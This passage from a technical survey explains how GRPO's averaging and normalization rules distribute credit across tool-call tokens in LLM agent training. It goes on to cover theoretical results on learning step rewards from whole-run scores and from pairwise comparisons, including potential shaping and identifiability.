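An irrelevant call therefore changes the weight of every other step. If the agent adds a 200-token call to the successful run, trajectory averaging halves the weight of everything else in that run, including the choice that made it succeed. Token averaging slightly lowers each token's weight in both runs, to 1/1,400, and raises the successful run's share of the total weight from 17% to 29%.

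Trajectory averaging can also stop the credit for irrelevant steps from cancelling. Suppose a coding agent has already made the wrong repair, so its advantage $A$ will be negative whatever it does next. It can stop, leaving a run of $L_{\text{stop}}$ tokens, or make one more pointless call, leaving a run of $L_{\text{call}}$. If it makes the call with probability $p$, the average push on the log-odds of calling is proportional to

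$$p(1-p)\,A\left(\frac{1}{L_{\text{call}}} - \frac{1}{L_{\text{stop}}}\right).$$

The bracket is negative because the call makes the run longer. $A$ is also negative, so the push is positive and the pointless call becomes more common. After a correct repair, $A$ is positive and the same call becomes rarer. Trajectory averaging thus trains an agent toward shorter runs when it is succeeding and longer runs when it is failing. If all tokens have the same fixed weight, the bracket is zero. Token averaging comes close to this, since one extra call barely changes $N$ in a large batch.

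Token averaging has a different weakness. *EviRover* (2026), which trains agents that examine images, notes that a few unusually long runs can dominate an update, even if long runs fail no more often than short ones. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), which describes a framework for training agents, reports that token averaging can become unstable late in training when a batch contains many long failures. Its developers consider token averaging sound in principle but prefer to average within each run.

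### When failed runs contain more tool tokens

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines how token averaging affects tool calls in a common version of GRPO with *turn-level reward normalization*. The trainer labels each turn with its run's reward, then computes the group's mean and standard deviation over turns instead of runs. A failed run with four turns therefore counts twice as much in these statistics as a successful run with two.

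Take a task with pass-or-fail rewards and at least one run of each kind. Let the successful runs have $M^+$ turns in total and the failed runs $M^-$. The mean reward over turns is the share of turns that belong to successes, $p = M^+/(M^+ + M^-)$, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting the mean from 1 or 0 and dividing by the standard deviation gives

$$A^+ = \sqrt{M^-/M^+}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{M^+/M^-}.$$

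Now count only the tokens that make up tool calls, of which the successes contain $m^+$ and the failures $m^-$. Their summed credit is

$$m^+A^+ + m^-A^- = \sqrt{M^+M^-}\left(\frac{m^+}{M^+} - \frac{m^-}{M^-}\right).$$

The square root is positive, so the total credit for tool tokens has the same sign as the bracket. It is negative exactly when failed runs contain more tool tokens *per turn* than successful ones. The success rate affects the size of the total but not its sign.

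Suppose the successful run in our example has 2 turns and 20 tool tokens, and the failed run has 4 turns and 80 tool tokens. The advantages are $\sqrt{4/2} \approx +1.41$ and $-\sqrt{2/4} \approx -0.71$. The tool tokens receive $20 \times 1.41 - 80 \times 0.71 \approx -28.3$ in total, or −0.024 after division by the 1,200 tokens in the two runs. If the failed run had only 40 tool tokens, both runs would have 10 tool tokens per turn and the total would be zero. More turns alone don't make the total negative, because the normalization shrinks the penalty for each turn.

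Tool credit turns negative under different conditions with other combinations of normalization and averaging. With GRPO's usual normalization over runs, the advantages are +1 and −1. Token averaging then makes tool credit negative if failures have more tool tokens per run, which is more likely when failures are long. With trajectory averaging, the sign depends on the share of each run's text made up of tool calls. In the example, this share is 10% for the success and 8% for the failure, so tool credit is positive.

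Whether a negative total makes tool calls less likely depends on the credit the alternatives would have received, as with the superfluous printing step. A failed run penalizes its reasoning and final answer as well as its calls. In the main experiment of *When Credit Turns Against Tools*, a 3-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems with Python kept using its tools. Its accuracy peaked at 38.95% after 200 training steps and fell to 26.64% by step 500, below the 35% of a reference without tools. Between the first 200 steps and the last 300, the share of runs with a tool call rose from 67.8% to 72.1%, while the share of calls that executed successfully fell from 69.4% to 48.4%.

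The agent kept writing code, but the code got worse. Negative credit could plausibly cause this. Lowering one token's probability raises the probability of alternatives at the same position, and in the middle of a line of Python, most alternatives are mistakes. These changes cancel on average over everything the model might have written, but they don't necessarily cancel in a single batch.

### How length adds to the penalty

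The effect of the averaging rule can be separated from the rest. Let $c_i = (m_i/L_i)A_i$ be the tool credit of run $i$ per token written, where $m_i$ is its number of tool tokens. Trajectory averaging takes the plain mean of the $c_i$, and token averaging takes their mean weighted by length. The difference between a weighted and a plain mean is a covariance:

$$C_{\text{token}} - C_{\text{trajectory}} = \frac{\text{Cov}(L_i, c_i)}{\text{mean}(L_i)}.$$

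If longer runs have lower tool credit per token, token averaging gives a lower total than trajectory averaging. In the example, the tool credit per token, $c_i$, is +0.141 for the success and −0.057 for the failure. With the same turn-level advantages, trajectory averaging gives +0.042 and token averaging gives −0.024, so the weighting alone reverses the sign.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* computed total tool credit under both trajectory averaging and token averaging for each of the 500 batches in its training run. The total was negative in 8.2% of batches under trajectory averaging and 80.8% under token averaging. Switching from trajectory to token averaging changed the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches and from negative to positive in 1.0%.

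This calculation reweights recorded batches from one training run, so it doesn't show that an agent trained with trajectory averaging would have kept its accuracy. It's also unclear which change caused the other. The gap in tool tokens per turn grew from about 24 to 122 as performance declined, but the decline could have widened the gap, because an agent that writes worse code will produce longer failures with more calls.

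Other papers explain similar failures differently. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) attributes the collapse of search agents to a process in which the probability of both correct and incorrect responses stagnates or falls. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes a visual agent whose tool use fell from about 20% to 2% within 80 training steps while its accuracy rose to 59.2%, and concludes that GRPO's length bias cannot be the only cause. An agent may learn to do without tools it doesn't need.

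### Retries after a failed call

Agents tend to try again when a call fails. In the same mathematics experiment, the trained agent called a tool in the next turn after 89.4% of failed first calls and 11.9% of successful ones. After that first turn, it wrote a median of 2,048 tokens if the call had failed and 107 if it had succeeded.

Suppose an agent's script crashes because of a typing error. The agent corrects the error and the script runs, but the agent then misreads the output and gives a wrong answer. In the two-run example, the typing error, the correction and the misreading would all receive −0.71 per token, even though the correction was sound and the run would have been no better without it. Each retry also adds tokens, which gives the failed run more weight under token averaging.

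Corrections in successful runs receive positive credit, but there are fewer of them. The 3-billion-parameter model had a retry rate of 60.6% in failed runs and 36.0% in successful ones, and three other models showed the same pattern. Part of the problem is that the baseline doesn't account for the agent's lower chance of success after a crash, so its next action is likely to receive negative credit whatever it is. A critic would subtract the lower value of that state and could give a good correction positive credit. Without a critic, the agent has to learn the value of correcting its code by comparison with runs in which it gave up.

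### TACA

The remedy proposed in *When Credit Turns Against Tools* is Transition-Aware Credit Assignment, or TACA. It keeps token averaging and adds three corrections.

- *Advantage Projection* computes the average advantage of all tool tokens in a group. If the average is negative, it adds the same amount to each of them to bring the average up to zero. In the example the average is −0.28, so tool tokens in the success go from 1.41 to 1.70 and those in the failure from −0.71 to −0.42. The difference between the two runs stays the same.
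- *Decision Contrast* compares the average reward of runs that used a tool with that of runs that answered directly. It adds a multiple of the difference to the tokens that open a tool call and subtracts it from those that open a direct answer. The correction shrinks if there were few runs of either kind.
- *Supervised Replay* stores tool calls from successful runs and trains the model to reproduce them.

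TACA raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks to 33.24%, from 28.63% with turn-normalized GRPO, the method it builds on. Accuracy rose from 39.90% to 43.51% for the 3-billion model and from 42.59% to 45.97% for the 7-billion model. A small Llama model gained 1.56 points. The 1.5-billion Qwen model's unit-test score on programming problems also rose from 41.98 to 53.70, and its success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, rose from 56.8% to 67.2%.

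All three parts seem to matter. Removing Advantage Projection lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 2.97 points, removing Decision Contrast lowered it by 2.66, and removing Supervised Replay lowered it by 3.03. Replay therefore contributed as much as the correction of negative credit, although it is a form of imitation and doesn't change the credit assigned to the current runs. The training runs had at most six turns and used one random seed, so the results are weak evidence about coding agents that take a hundred turns.

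Advantage Projection can only raise the credit of tool tokens. Within a call, this works like a change of baseline, but when the agent chooses between calling and answering, it gives extra credit to calling, whether or not the call is useful. Most of the runs that Ye and colleagues examined contained at least one removable call. Over the first 100 training steps, the TACA agent used tools in 75.8% of its runs, while an agent trained with another method, ReTool, used them in 1.5%. Their training accuracies were almost the same, at 48.1% and 49.2%. TACA did better on the test problems, so the calls may have been worth keeping, but there was little evidence of this in its training reward.

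### Whether long failures should count more

Some researchers argue that long failures deserve their extra weight. Dr. GRPO (Zichen Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides each response's terms by a constant instead of by the response's length, so every token counts equally. It also drops the division by the standard deviation. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that operate websites from screenshots. Its baseline divides each run's terms by the number of steps in the run. At the start of training, failures averaged 12.5 steps and successes 5.1, so a token in a typical success counted about 2.4 times as much as one in a typical failure.

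Most of these failures came from running out of steps, not from a clearly wrong action. In these cases the mistake is the length of the run, and dividing by length reduces the penalty for it. Bai and colleagues divided by a constant of 10 instead of the number of steps. Test success stayed about the same, but runs became shorter. With the original division, responses also grew by about a third, because the prompt told the agent to keep notes and it added an entry at almost every step. Asking the agent to compress its notes didn't solve the problem, and raising the step limits made it worse. With the constant, each training step took 18–19% less time by the end of training than at the start, compared with 4–5% less with the original division.

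*When Credit Turns Against Tools* tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics tasks. Dr. GRPO scored 29.04%, only 0.4 points above the turn-normalized version. The small gap isn't surprising, since token averaging already gives all tokens in a batch equal weight. The paper includes no comparison that isolates trajectory averaging, which would directly test its explanation.

*Outcome-Mass Alignment* argues the opposite, that every run should count equally regardless of length. In its example of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure, the failure carries 79.5% of the weight under token averaging. The method normalizes rewards over runs instead of turns, and it averages within each run first. The table shows the effect of each change on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. The third column gives the average credit across all tokens in a two-turn success and a four-turn failure with equally long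 turns.

| Rewards normalized over | Averaging | Average credit in example | Success, 1.5B model (one seed) | Success, 3B model (mean of two seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| turns | token | 0 | 73.4% | 70.3% |
| runs | token | −0.33 | 38.3% | 66.8% |
| turns | trajectory | +0.35 | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| runs | trajectory | 0 | 82.8% | 86.3% |

Normalizing over runs while keeping token averaging did worst at both model sizes and was the only combination with negative average credit. Turn-level normalization had limited the penalty on long failures, which dominated once it was removed. On WebShop, where failures weren't consistently longer, the full method raised the smaller model's success rate from 65.6% to 70.3% but lowered the larger model's from 64.8% to 57.0%.

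The worst combination in the table and the rule that worked well for Bai and colleagues both normalize over runs and count all tokens equally, so they give tokens the same relative weights. The studies used different models, tasks and step limits, and Bai and colleagues used a single seed, so it is unclear why the results differ. One possible reason is the size of the imbalance, since ALFWorld failures can be several times as long as successes.

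*Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is one of two proposals that try to keep long failures from dominating without giving each of their tokens less weight as a run grows. It averages over tokens separately for successes and failures, then weights the two averages by the number of runs in each group. Huang and colleagues tested it on single answers to mathematics and coding problems, not on agents. After training on one dataset, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 46.95% with this method, against 44.81% with trajectory averaging and 43.60% with token averaging. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same data, the method scored slightly lower than trajectory averaging. Huang and colleagues conclude that token averaging suits responses of widely varying length, and trajectory averaging suits cases where failures are much longer than successes.

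*SPO++* (2026) keeps token averaging but counts each run once per token when it normalizes the advantages. The 200-token success then gets an advantage of +2.24 and the 1,000-token failure gets −0.45. Credit now sums to zero across all tokens, and the tool tokens receive a total of about +8.9 before division by $N$, instead of −28.3. Since every token still has the same weight, an agent gains almost nothing by prolonging a run that is already bound to fail.

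## What total scores reveal about single steps

GRPO compares each run only with the others in its group, whichever averaging rule the trainer uses. A trainer could instead treat credit assignment as a statistics problem, keeping records of many runs and looking for step rewards that fit all their scores at once. Suppose every step has a hidden reward and the trainer sees only the sum for each run. Each run then gives one equation in which the hidden rewards are the unknowns.

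### Solving the repair example

Let $p$ be the reward for printing the working directory, $r$ the reward for picking the right file and $w$ the reward for picking the wrong one. Leave out, for now, the steps that every run takes. Run 1 printed, picked the right file and scored 1. Run 4 picked the right file without printing and also scored 1. This gives

$$p + r = 1, \qquad r = 1,$$

so $p = 0$ and printing was worth nothing. Runs 2 and 3 add $w = 0$ and $p + w = 0$, which agree with this.

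The equations isolate printing by comparing runs that picked the same file. GRPO doesn't make this comparison, so coincidences distort its credit more easily. In the earlier table of 16 printing patterns, GRPO's total credit for printing was exactly zero in six, while the equations give exactly zero in 12. The equations can't isolate printing in the other four because no two runs differ only in printing. For example, if both successes printed and neither failure did, then $p + r = 1$ and $w = 0$, but the equations don't determine $p$ and $r$ separately. A few more runs would usually be enough to determine both.

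More runs don't help with steps that occur in all of them. Let $c$ be the combined reward for listing the directory and reading the failing test. The four equations become

$$c + p + r = 1, \quad c + w = 0, \quad c + p + w = 0, \quad c + r = 1.$$

The equations still give $p = 0$ and $r - w = 1$, but $c$ could be anything. If $c = 0$, the right file is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If $c = 1$, they are worth 0 and −1. The agent should pick the right file in either case. But the shared steps add the same amount to every total, so the equations show no more about what those steps are worth than GRPO did.

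### Least squares on whole runs

Real scores are noisy, so no set of step rewards will fit them exactly. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, use the set that fits best. Let $n_k(s,a)$ be the number of times run $k$ took action $a$ in state $s$, and $R_k$ its total score. The estimated rewards minimize

$$\sum_k \Big(\sum_{s,a} n_k(s,a)\, r(s,a) - R_k\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)^2.$$

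The second term keeps the estimates small where the data don't determine them. If two steps always occur together, this term splits their joint reward equally.

The estimate is accurate for combinations of steps that appear in many past runs and uncertain for others. Efroni and colleagues direct exploration with an algorithm that picks the policy with the highest estimated total plus a margin for uncertainty, so it keeps trying policies whose value is still uncertain. Finding that policy is computationally hard, so they also give a faster version that adds random noise to the estimated rewards and then plans as if the noisy rewards were true.

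The guarantee concerns *regret*, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy over $K$ runs. When the agent must also learn how the environment responds, the regret grows at most in proportion to

$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ the number of actions and $H$ the number of steps in a run. The average shortfall per run therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$, and halving it takes four times as many runs. The result assumes that the score really is a sum of step rewards and that the states are few enough to list in a table.

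It also matters that the trainer can see the steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Zhuo and colleagues showing that if a learner sees only the total and no record of the run, its worst-case regret must grow exponentially with $H$.

### Pass-or-fail scores

Many agent tasks return only a pass or a fail. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study this case with a logistic model. Each run has a hidden score $z$, a weighted sum of known features of the run with unknown weights, and succeeds with probability

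$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The learner estimates the weights from past successes and failures. Its regret again grows like the square root of the number of runs, though the constant factor can grow exponentially with the size of the weights.

The curve also complicates the choice of actions. An agent whose score is already high gains little from raising it further, so the best action can depend on what happened earlier in the run as well as on the current state. Planning over whole histories takes a lot of computation. Chatterji and colleagues have an efficient algorithm only for cases where the features add up over steps and the agent can explore every direction of the feature space. Its regret grows somewhat faster than that of planning over whole histories.

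How much would more frequent scores help? Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, divide each run into $m$ equal segments and score each one. If the scores are numerical sums, extra segments barely reduce the regret. If they are pass-or-fail labels from a logistic curve, the regret bound contains the factor

$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

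where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible step reward. With $H r_{\max} = 20$, this factor is about 22,000 for one label per run and 7.4 for five. Du and colleagues prove that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable. When a segment's hidden total is very high or very low, the label is almost always the same, so it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. GRPO has a similar problem with groups in which every run succeeds or every run fails.

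Liu and colleagues find the same contrast when known features describe the states, which allows for far more states than a table. In their analysis, letting the algorithm choose where to divide each run brings no substantial gain over equal segments. Both studies need someone to judge each segment separately, which is a problem for tasks like software repair, where dividing the run doesn't produce a test suite for its first half.

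### The price of seeing only totals

It is natural to expect that learning from totals requires far more data than learning from step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that under certain conditions it doesn't. They consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded runs, fit step rewards to the totals by least squares, and use the fitted rewards to predict how well some other policy $\pi$ would do. The prediction error is at most of the order of

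$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with totals scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails.

The result depends on two assumptions. *Realizability* means that the true reward function is among the candidates. *Coverage* means that the recorded runs include the situations the new policy will meet, often enough to learn from. The number $C$ measures this:

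$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{\text{how often } \pi \text{ takes } a \text{ in } s}{\text{how often the recorded runs do}}.$$

The theorem needs the recorded data to cover only single steps, while earlier analyses often needed coverage of whole runs, which can be much harder to get. Suppose a run has 50 positions with two actions each, the recorded agent chose at random, and only the position matters about the state. A policy that always takes the first action does so twice as often as the recorded agent, so $C = 2$. But the recorded agent would produce that policy's exact run only about once in $10^{15}$ attempts.

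A reward fitted to total scores can be wrong about single steps if its errors cancel. It might be 0.3 too high for an early step and 0.3 too low for a later one, so that the totals are right whenever both occur but the prediction is wrong for a new policy that takes only the early step. Jia and colleagues show that this cannot happen on a large scale around states that the recorded runs visit often. Runs reach such a state by different routes, but what follows depends only on the state. If the error built up beforehand differed between routes, the later errors could not cancel all of the differences, and the fitted totals would be visibly wrong. A good fit therefore requires the error built up before each often-visited state to be nearly the same on every route.

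Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, also study recorded runs and calculate more exactly how many more are needed when the learner sees only totals. With step rewards between 0 and 1, getting within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs from totals alone. When the learner sees the reward for each step, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. By this comparison, learning from totals takes up to $H$ times as many runs, or up to a hundred times as many for a task of 100 steps. Their algorithm is cautious about policies that the data support poorly, so the data need to cover only the best policy. It also assumes *completeness*: when the learner uses any candidate estimate of future value to compute the value one step earlier, the result must also be among its candidates.

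The extra factor appears even in a fixed chain of positions with two actions at each, so neither exploration nor an unpredictable environment explains it. Du and colleagues found almost no loss from numerical totals, probably because their totals are less noisy. Each step in their model adds independent noise, so the variance of a total grows like $H$. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and $H$ that is right on average, and the variance of these noisier labels, which include pass-or-fail labels, can reach $H^2/4$.

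### An exponential gap

An agent that gathers its own data has to find informative runs as well as learn from them. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that it can do both with roughly $H$ times as many runs as a comparable algorithm that sees step rewards. Besides realizability and completeness, they assume *coverability*, which means that a single data distribution would cover every policy the learner might consider. The learner doesn't need to know that distribution.

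Their algorithm fits the step rewards and the values of states together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the rewards first and exploring afterwards can leave the agent stuck in a region where its runs provide no new information, and then no number of runs is enough. If the environment responds predictably to each action, a simpler algorithm works and doesn't need completeness.

Without coverability, learning from totals can take far more runs than learning from step rewards, even when each run is short. Chen and colleagues construct tasks with two steps, a known environment and rewards that depend on $d$ unknown numbers. About $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs are enough with step rewards, but with totals alone the number of runs must grow exponentially with $d$. The learner can't see in the sum the structure that is visible in each reward separately, so it has to search for a direction in $d$-dimensional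 space while nearly every attempt gets the same score.

The score may also be closer to a product than a sum. For example, a repair that needs both the right file and the right edit scores nothing if only one is right. Ren and Xie prove that when a run succeeds only if every step does, a learner may need about $2^H$ recorded runs of $H$ steps, even if the data cover every step of the best policy well. For 20 steps with two options each, their bound implies that the learner may need more than 260,000 runs to get the average shortfall below one eighth. Motwani and colleagues met the same difficulty with chains of word problems. If exactly one option is right at each step and the trainer marks every step, a single run is enough, because a step marked wrong shows that the other option was right.

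### What carries over to language-model agents

Coverage is the hardest of these assumptions to transfer to language models. A language model's state is its whole record so far, so two runs that differ in one early command never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then becomes coverage of whole runs, which brings back the $10^{15}$ from the example above. A neural network can treat similar records alike, which ought to help. Ren and Xie note that a definition of coverage could allow for this, but their theorems use the strict ratio.

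Realizability, by contrast, becomes easy to satisfy. If the last state contains the whole run, a reward function can fit every total by giving the entire score to the last step and zero to every other step. When the only reward comes at the end, this is the true reward function. The theorems guarantee good predictions of totals, or a good policy after further planning, and neither guarantee requires the fitted rewards to identify the step that mattered. Identifying that step requires an estimate of each step's advantage, which later sections cover along with neural networks that redistribute returns over steps. Several of these results also hold, with different constants, when numerical totals are replaced by comparisons between runs, which the next section covers.

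Most of the algorithms behind these theorems fit an explicit reward function and explore or plan with it, whereas GRPO does neither. The method in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) is closer to GRPO because it credits each action with the loss of the whole run. The loss from earlier steps cancels out on average, as a baseline does, so the method doesn't need to divide the total among the steps. Lancewicki and Mansour prove that, for a known environment, the best achievable regret is proportional to $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ with totals, compared with $H\sqrt{SAK}$ with step losses. But their method needs a table of states, weights each action by how rarely the policy takes it, and adds a bonus for exploration. Efroni and colleagues warn that plain policy gradients on totals can need exponentially many runs when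 exploration is hard.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study that problem in a simplified language model, where only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response of $N$ tokens. If the model already produces that response with probability $\alpha$, a variant of policy gradient can reach an error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of reward checks proportional to $1/\alpha + 1/\varepsilon$. If the model does no better than guessing among $k$ tokens at each position, $1/\alpha$ is $k^N$, and in the worst case no method that checks only finished responses can avoid this exponential growth in the number of checks.

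This doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues. A trainer may be able to learn an accurate reward model from a modest number of runs, while the agent still needs exponentially many attempts to find a response that the reward model scores highly. It is also compatible with the results for the agents mentioned earlier that kept their lead over untrained models as the number of attempts grew, since the bound is a worst case and a small chance of success can be enough to start from. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B with its base version on a set of mathematics problems. Post-training had raised the estimated likelihood of a correct answer over much of the set, but on the hardest problems the estimate was zero for both models.

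When each of $N$ tokens has $k$ options, checking each token as the model writes it lowers the worst-case number of checks from about $k^N$ to about $Nk$, leaving aside factors common to both. With 10 options at each of 20 positions, that is 200 checks instead of $10^{20}$. But this result assumes a checker that has the one correct response and can identify exactly where an attempt departs from it. Few agent tasks come with such a checker, and a bug with several possible repairs has no single correct sequence of commands to compare with.

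## Learning step rewards from pairwise comparisons of total returns

Least squares needs a number for every run, but a trainer may have only a ranking. A person or another model reads two attempts at a task and picks the better one, or the tests pass after one attempt and fail after the other. Step rewards can be fitted to such choices too. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularized the approach in 2017, and developers of chat models later adopted it to train on human feedback. (DPO and iStar apply the same kind of loss to the agent's own probabilities, which the next section covers.)

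### The loss and its gradient

Each run gets a total score, which is the sum of its fitted step rewards:

$$\hat R(\tau) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t).$$

The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a judge prefers run $\tau^+$ to run $\tau^-$:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = \hat R(\tau^+) - \hat R(\tau^-).$$

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. If the judge preferred $\tau^+$, the loss for that comparison is $-\log P$. Training adjusts the step rewards to minimize the sum of these losses.

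The derivative of $-\log P$ with respect to $\Delta$ is $-(1-P)$. Every time a step occurs in the preferred run, its reward adds to $\Delta$ once, and every time it occurs in the other run, its reward subtracts once. If step $x$ occurs $n^+(x)$ times in the preferred run and $n^-(x)$ times in the other, gradient descent changes its reward in proportion to

$$(1 - P)\,\big[n^+(x) - n^-(x)\big].$$

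The update therefore raises the estimated reward for every step in the preferred run by the same amount and lowers it for every step in the other run by that amount. A step that occurs equally often in both runs keeps its estimate. The factor $1-P$ is the probability the model assigned to the wrong ranking, so a comparison it already predicts correctly with confidence has little effect.

Learning step rewards from comparisons of total returns is much like trajectory-level credit, except that it updates a reward function instead of the policy. The loss depends on the step rewards only through the differences between the compared totals, so any error in the step rewards that preserves those differences doesn't change the loss. Further training on the same pairs won't correct such an error.

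### Clearing the printing step

In the repair example, let $p$ again be the reward for printing the working directory, $r$ the reward for picking the right file and $w$ the reward for picking the wrong one. Run 1 printed the directory and picked the right file. It beat run 2, which didn't print the directory and picked the wrong file. The difference in totals is $p + r - w$. If all three rewards start at zero, the first update raises $p$ and $r$ and lowers $w$, all by the same amount.

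Two explanations fit this comparison equally well. Either the right file is worth 1 and printing is worth 0, or printing is worth 1 and the file makes no difference. The table shows the difference in total return under each explanation for all four success-failure pairs.

| Comparison | Difference in totals | If only the file counts | If only printing counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 beats run 2 | $p + r - w$ | 1 | 1 |
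| Run 4 beats run 3 | $r - p - w$ | 1 | −1 |
| Run 1 beats run 3 | $r - w$ | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 beats run 2 | $r - w$ | 1 | 0 |

Run 4 succeeded without printing and run 3 failed after printing, so "run 4 beats run 3" contradicts the idea that printing is what counts. The loss for that pair is 0.31 if only the file counts and 1.31 if only printing does. The comparisons of runs 1 and 2 and of runs 4 and 3 together give

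$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(r-w+p)}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{-(r-w-p)}\big),$$

which doesn't change if $p$ changes sign, and which is smallest at $p = 0$ for any value of $r - w$. The loss has then cleared printing. The other two pairs show that the file matters, but printing cancels out of them, so they can't determine $p$.

If both successes had printed and neither failure had, all four differences would be $p + r - w$, and the loss, like least squares, could not separate the effect of printing from that of the file. The loss can therefore distinguish an irrelevant step from the real cause only if the comparisons include runs in which one occurred without the other.

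This method is closely related to GRPO. Suppose two runs in a group of four succeed and two fail, and a trainer pairs each success with each failure, starting with all step rewards at zero. Each pair then has $P = 0.5$, and the total push on $p$ is the number of successes that printed minus the number of failures that printed. GRPO gives printing the same total credit, so the first update credits the same coincidences as GRPO. The fitted reward has an advantage later, because the trainer can pool comparisons from many groups and keep fitting until the file accounts for the results.

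Allowing ties would also help. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, let the judge express no preference, in which case the loss gives each ranking half the weight. Runs 1 and 4 both succeeded and differ only in printing, so if the judge calls them a tie, this loss is smallest when $p = 0$. A trainer who pairs only successes with failures doesn't get this evidence.

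### What unlimited comparisons leave open

The example assumes that picking the right file has the same reward whether or not the agent printed first. But a language model's state is the whole record of the run so far, so a reward model can give different rewards in the two cases. Suppose it gives 5 for printing. After printing, it gives −4 for the right file and −5 for the wrong one, and without printing it gives 1 and 0. With or without printing, a run then totals 1 if the agent picks the right file and 0 if it picks the wrong one, as it should. Comparing whole runs therefore can't reveal that the reward for printing is wrong.

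This is a case of *potential shaping*, which Andrew Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Take any reward function and assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state. The shaped reward adds the change in potential from one state to the next:

$$r'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

(If later rewards are discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, $\Phi(s_{t+1})$ is multiplied by $\gamma$.) When we add up the rewards of a run, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potentials of the final and starting states remain. The final potential is zero by definition, so the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. If every run starts with the same potential, all totals change by the same amount and their differences stay the same. In the example, $\Phi$ is 5 just after printing and zero everywhere else, so printing gains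 5 and the next step loses 5.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much can be learned about step rewards from unlimited data of different kinds, in environments with a finite number of states. Their "noisy" comparisons come from a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and their "noiseless" comparisons come from a judge who always prefers the higher total.

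| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact totals of whole runs | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards of steps that no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states; rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole runs | At least the above, and multiplication of all rewards by a positive constant |
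| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible steps and multiplication by a positive constant; in some environments, any change that keeps single-step rewards in order and zero at zero |

A judge who makes mistakes provides more information than one who doesn't, because a Bradley-Terry judge makes more mistakes when two totals are close, so the error rate shows how far apart they are. A noiseless judge reveals only the order. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0, and a risky one is equally likely to yield a gain or a loss, where the loss is 10. The risky action is worth taking if the gain is 11 but not if it is 9, yet a noiseless judge ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases. This problem disappears with pass-or-fail scores, because there are only two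 levels and the order determines everything except the scale. It can return when scores are continuous, as they are for office tasks in *K2-Horizon*.

Unreachable steps can matter if the agent later gets a new tool that lets it reach them. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a new environment allows very different states from the old one, the learned reward there depends mostly on how the learning algorithm happens to generalize.

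Potential shaping preserves the best policies, so it does no harm to an agent that maximizes the total reward, but it can distort credit assignment. If a trainer scales each step's update by that step's own fitted reward, printing gets a credit of 5. If the trainer instead uses the sum of the fitted rewards from that step onward, shaping changes the credit at step $t$ by $-\Phi(s_t)$, which averages out like any other baseline. Fitted step rewards are therefore much safer to sum than to use individually.

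One of these equivalent rewards equals the advantage on average. If $\Phi(s)$ is the value $V(s)$ of state $s$, the shaped reward is $r + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and its average after a given action is that action's advantage. Comparisons of whole runs are therefore compatible with ideal credit, but they can't distinguish it from the other equivalent rewards.

### Accurate rankings and bad behaviour

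Even unlimited data leaves the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping. With limited data, a reward model can also learn features that merely correlate with success. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch.

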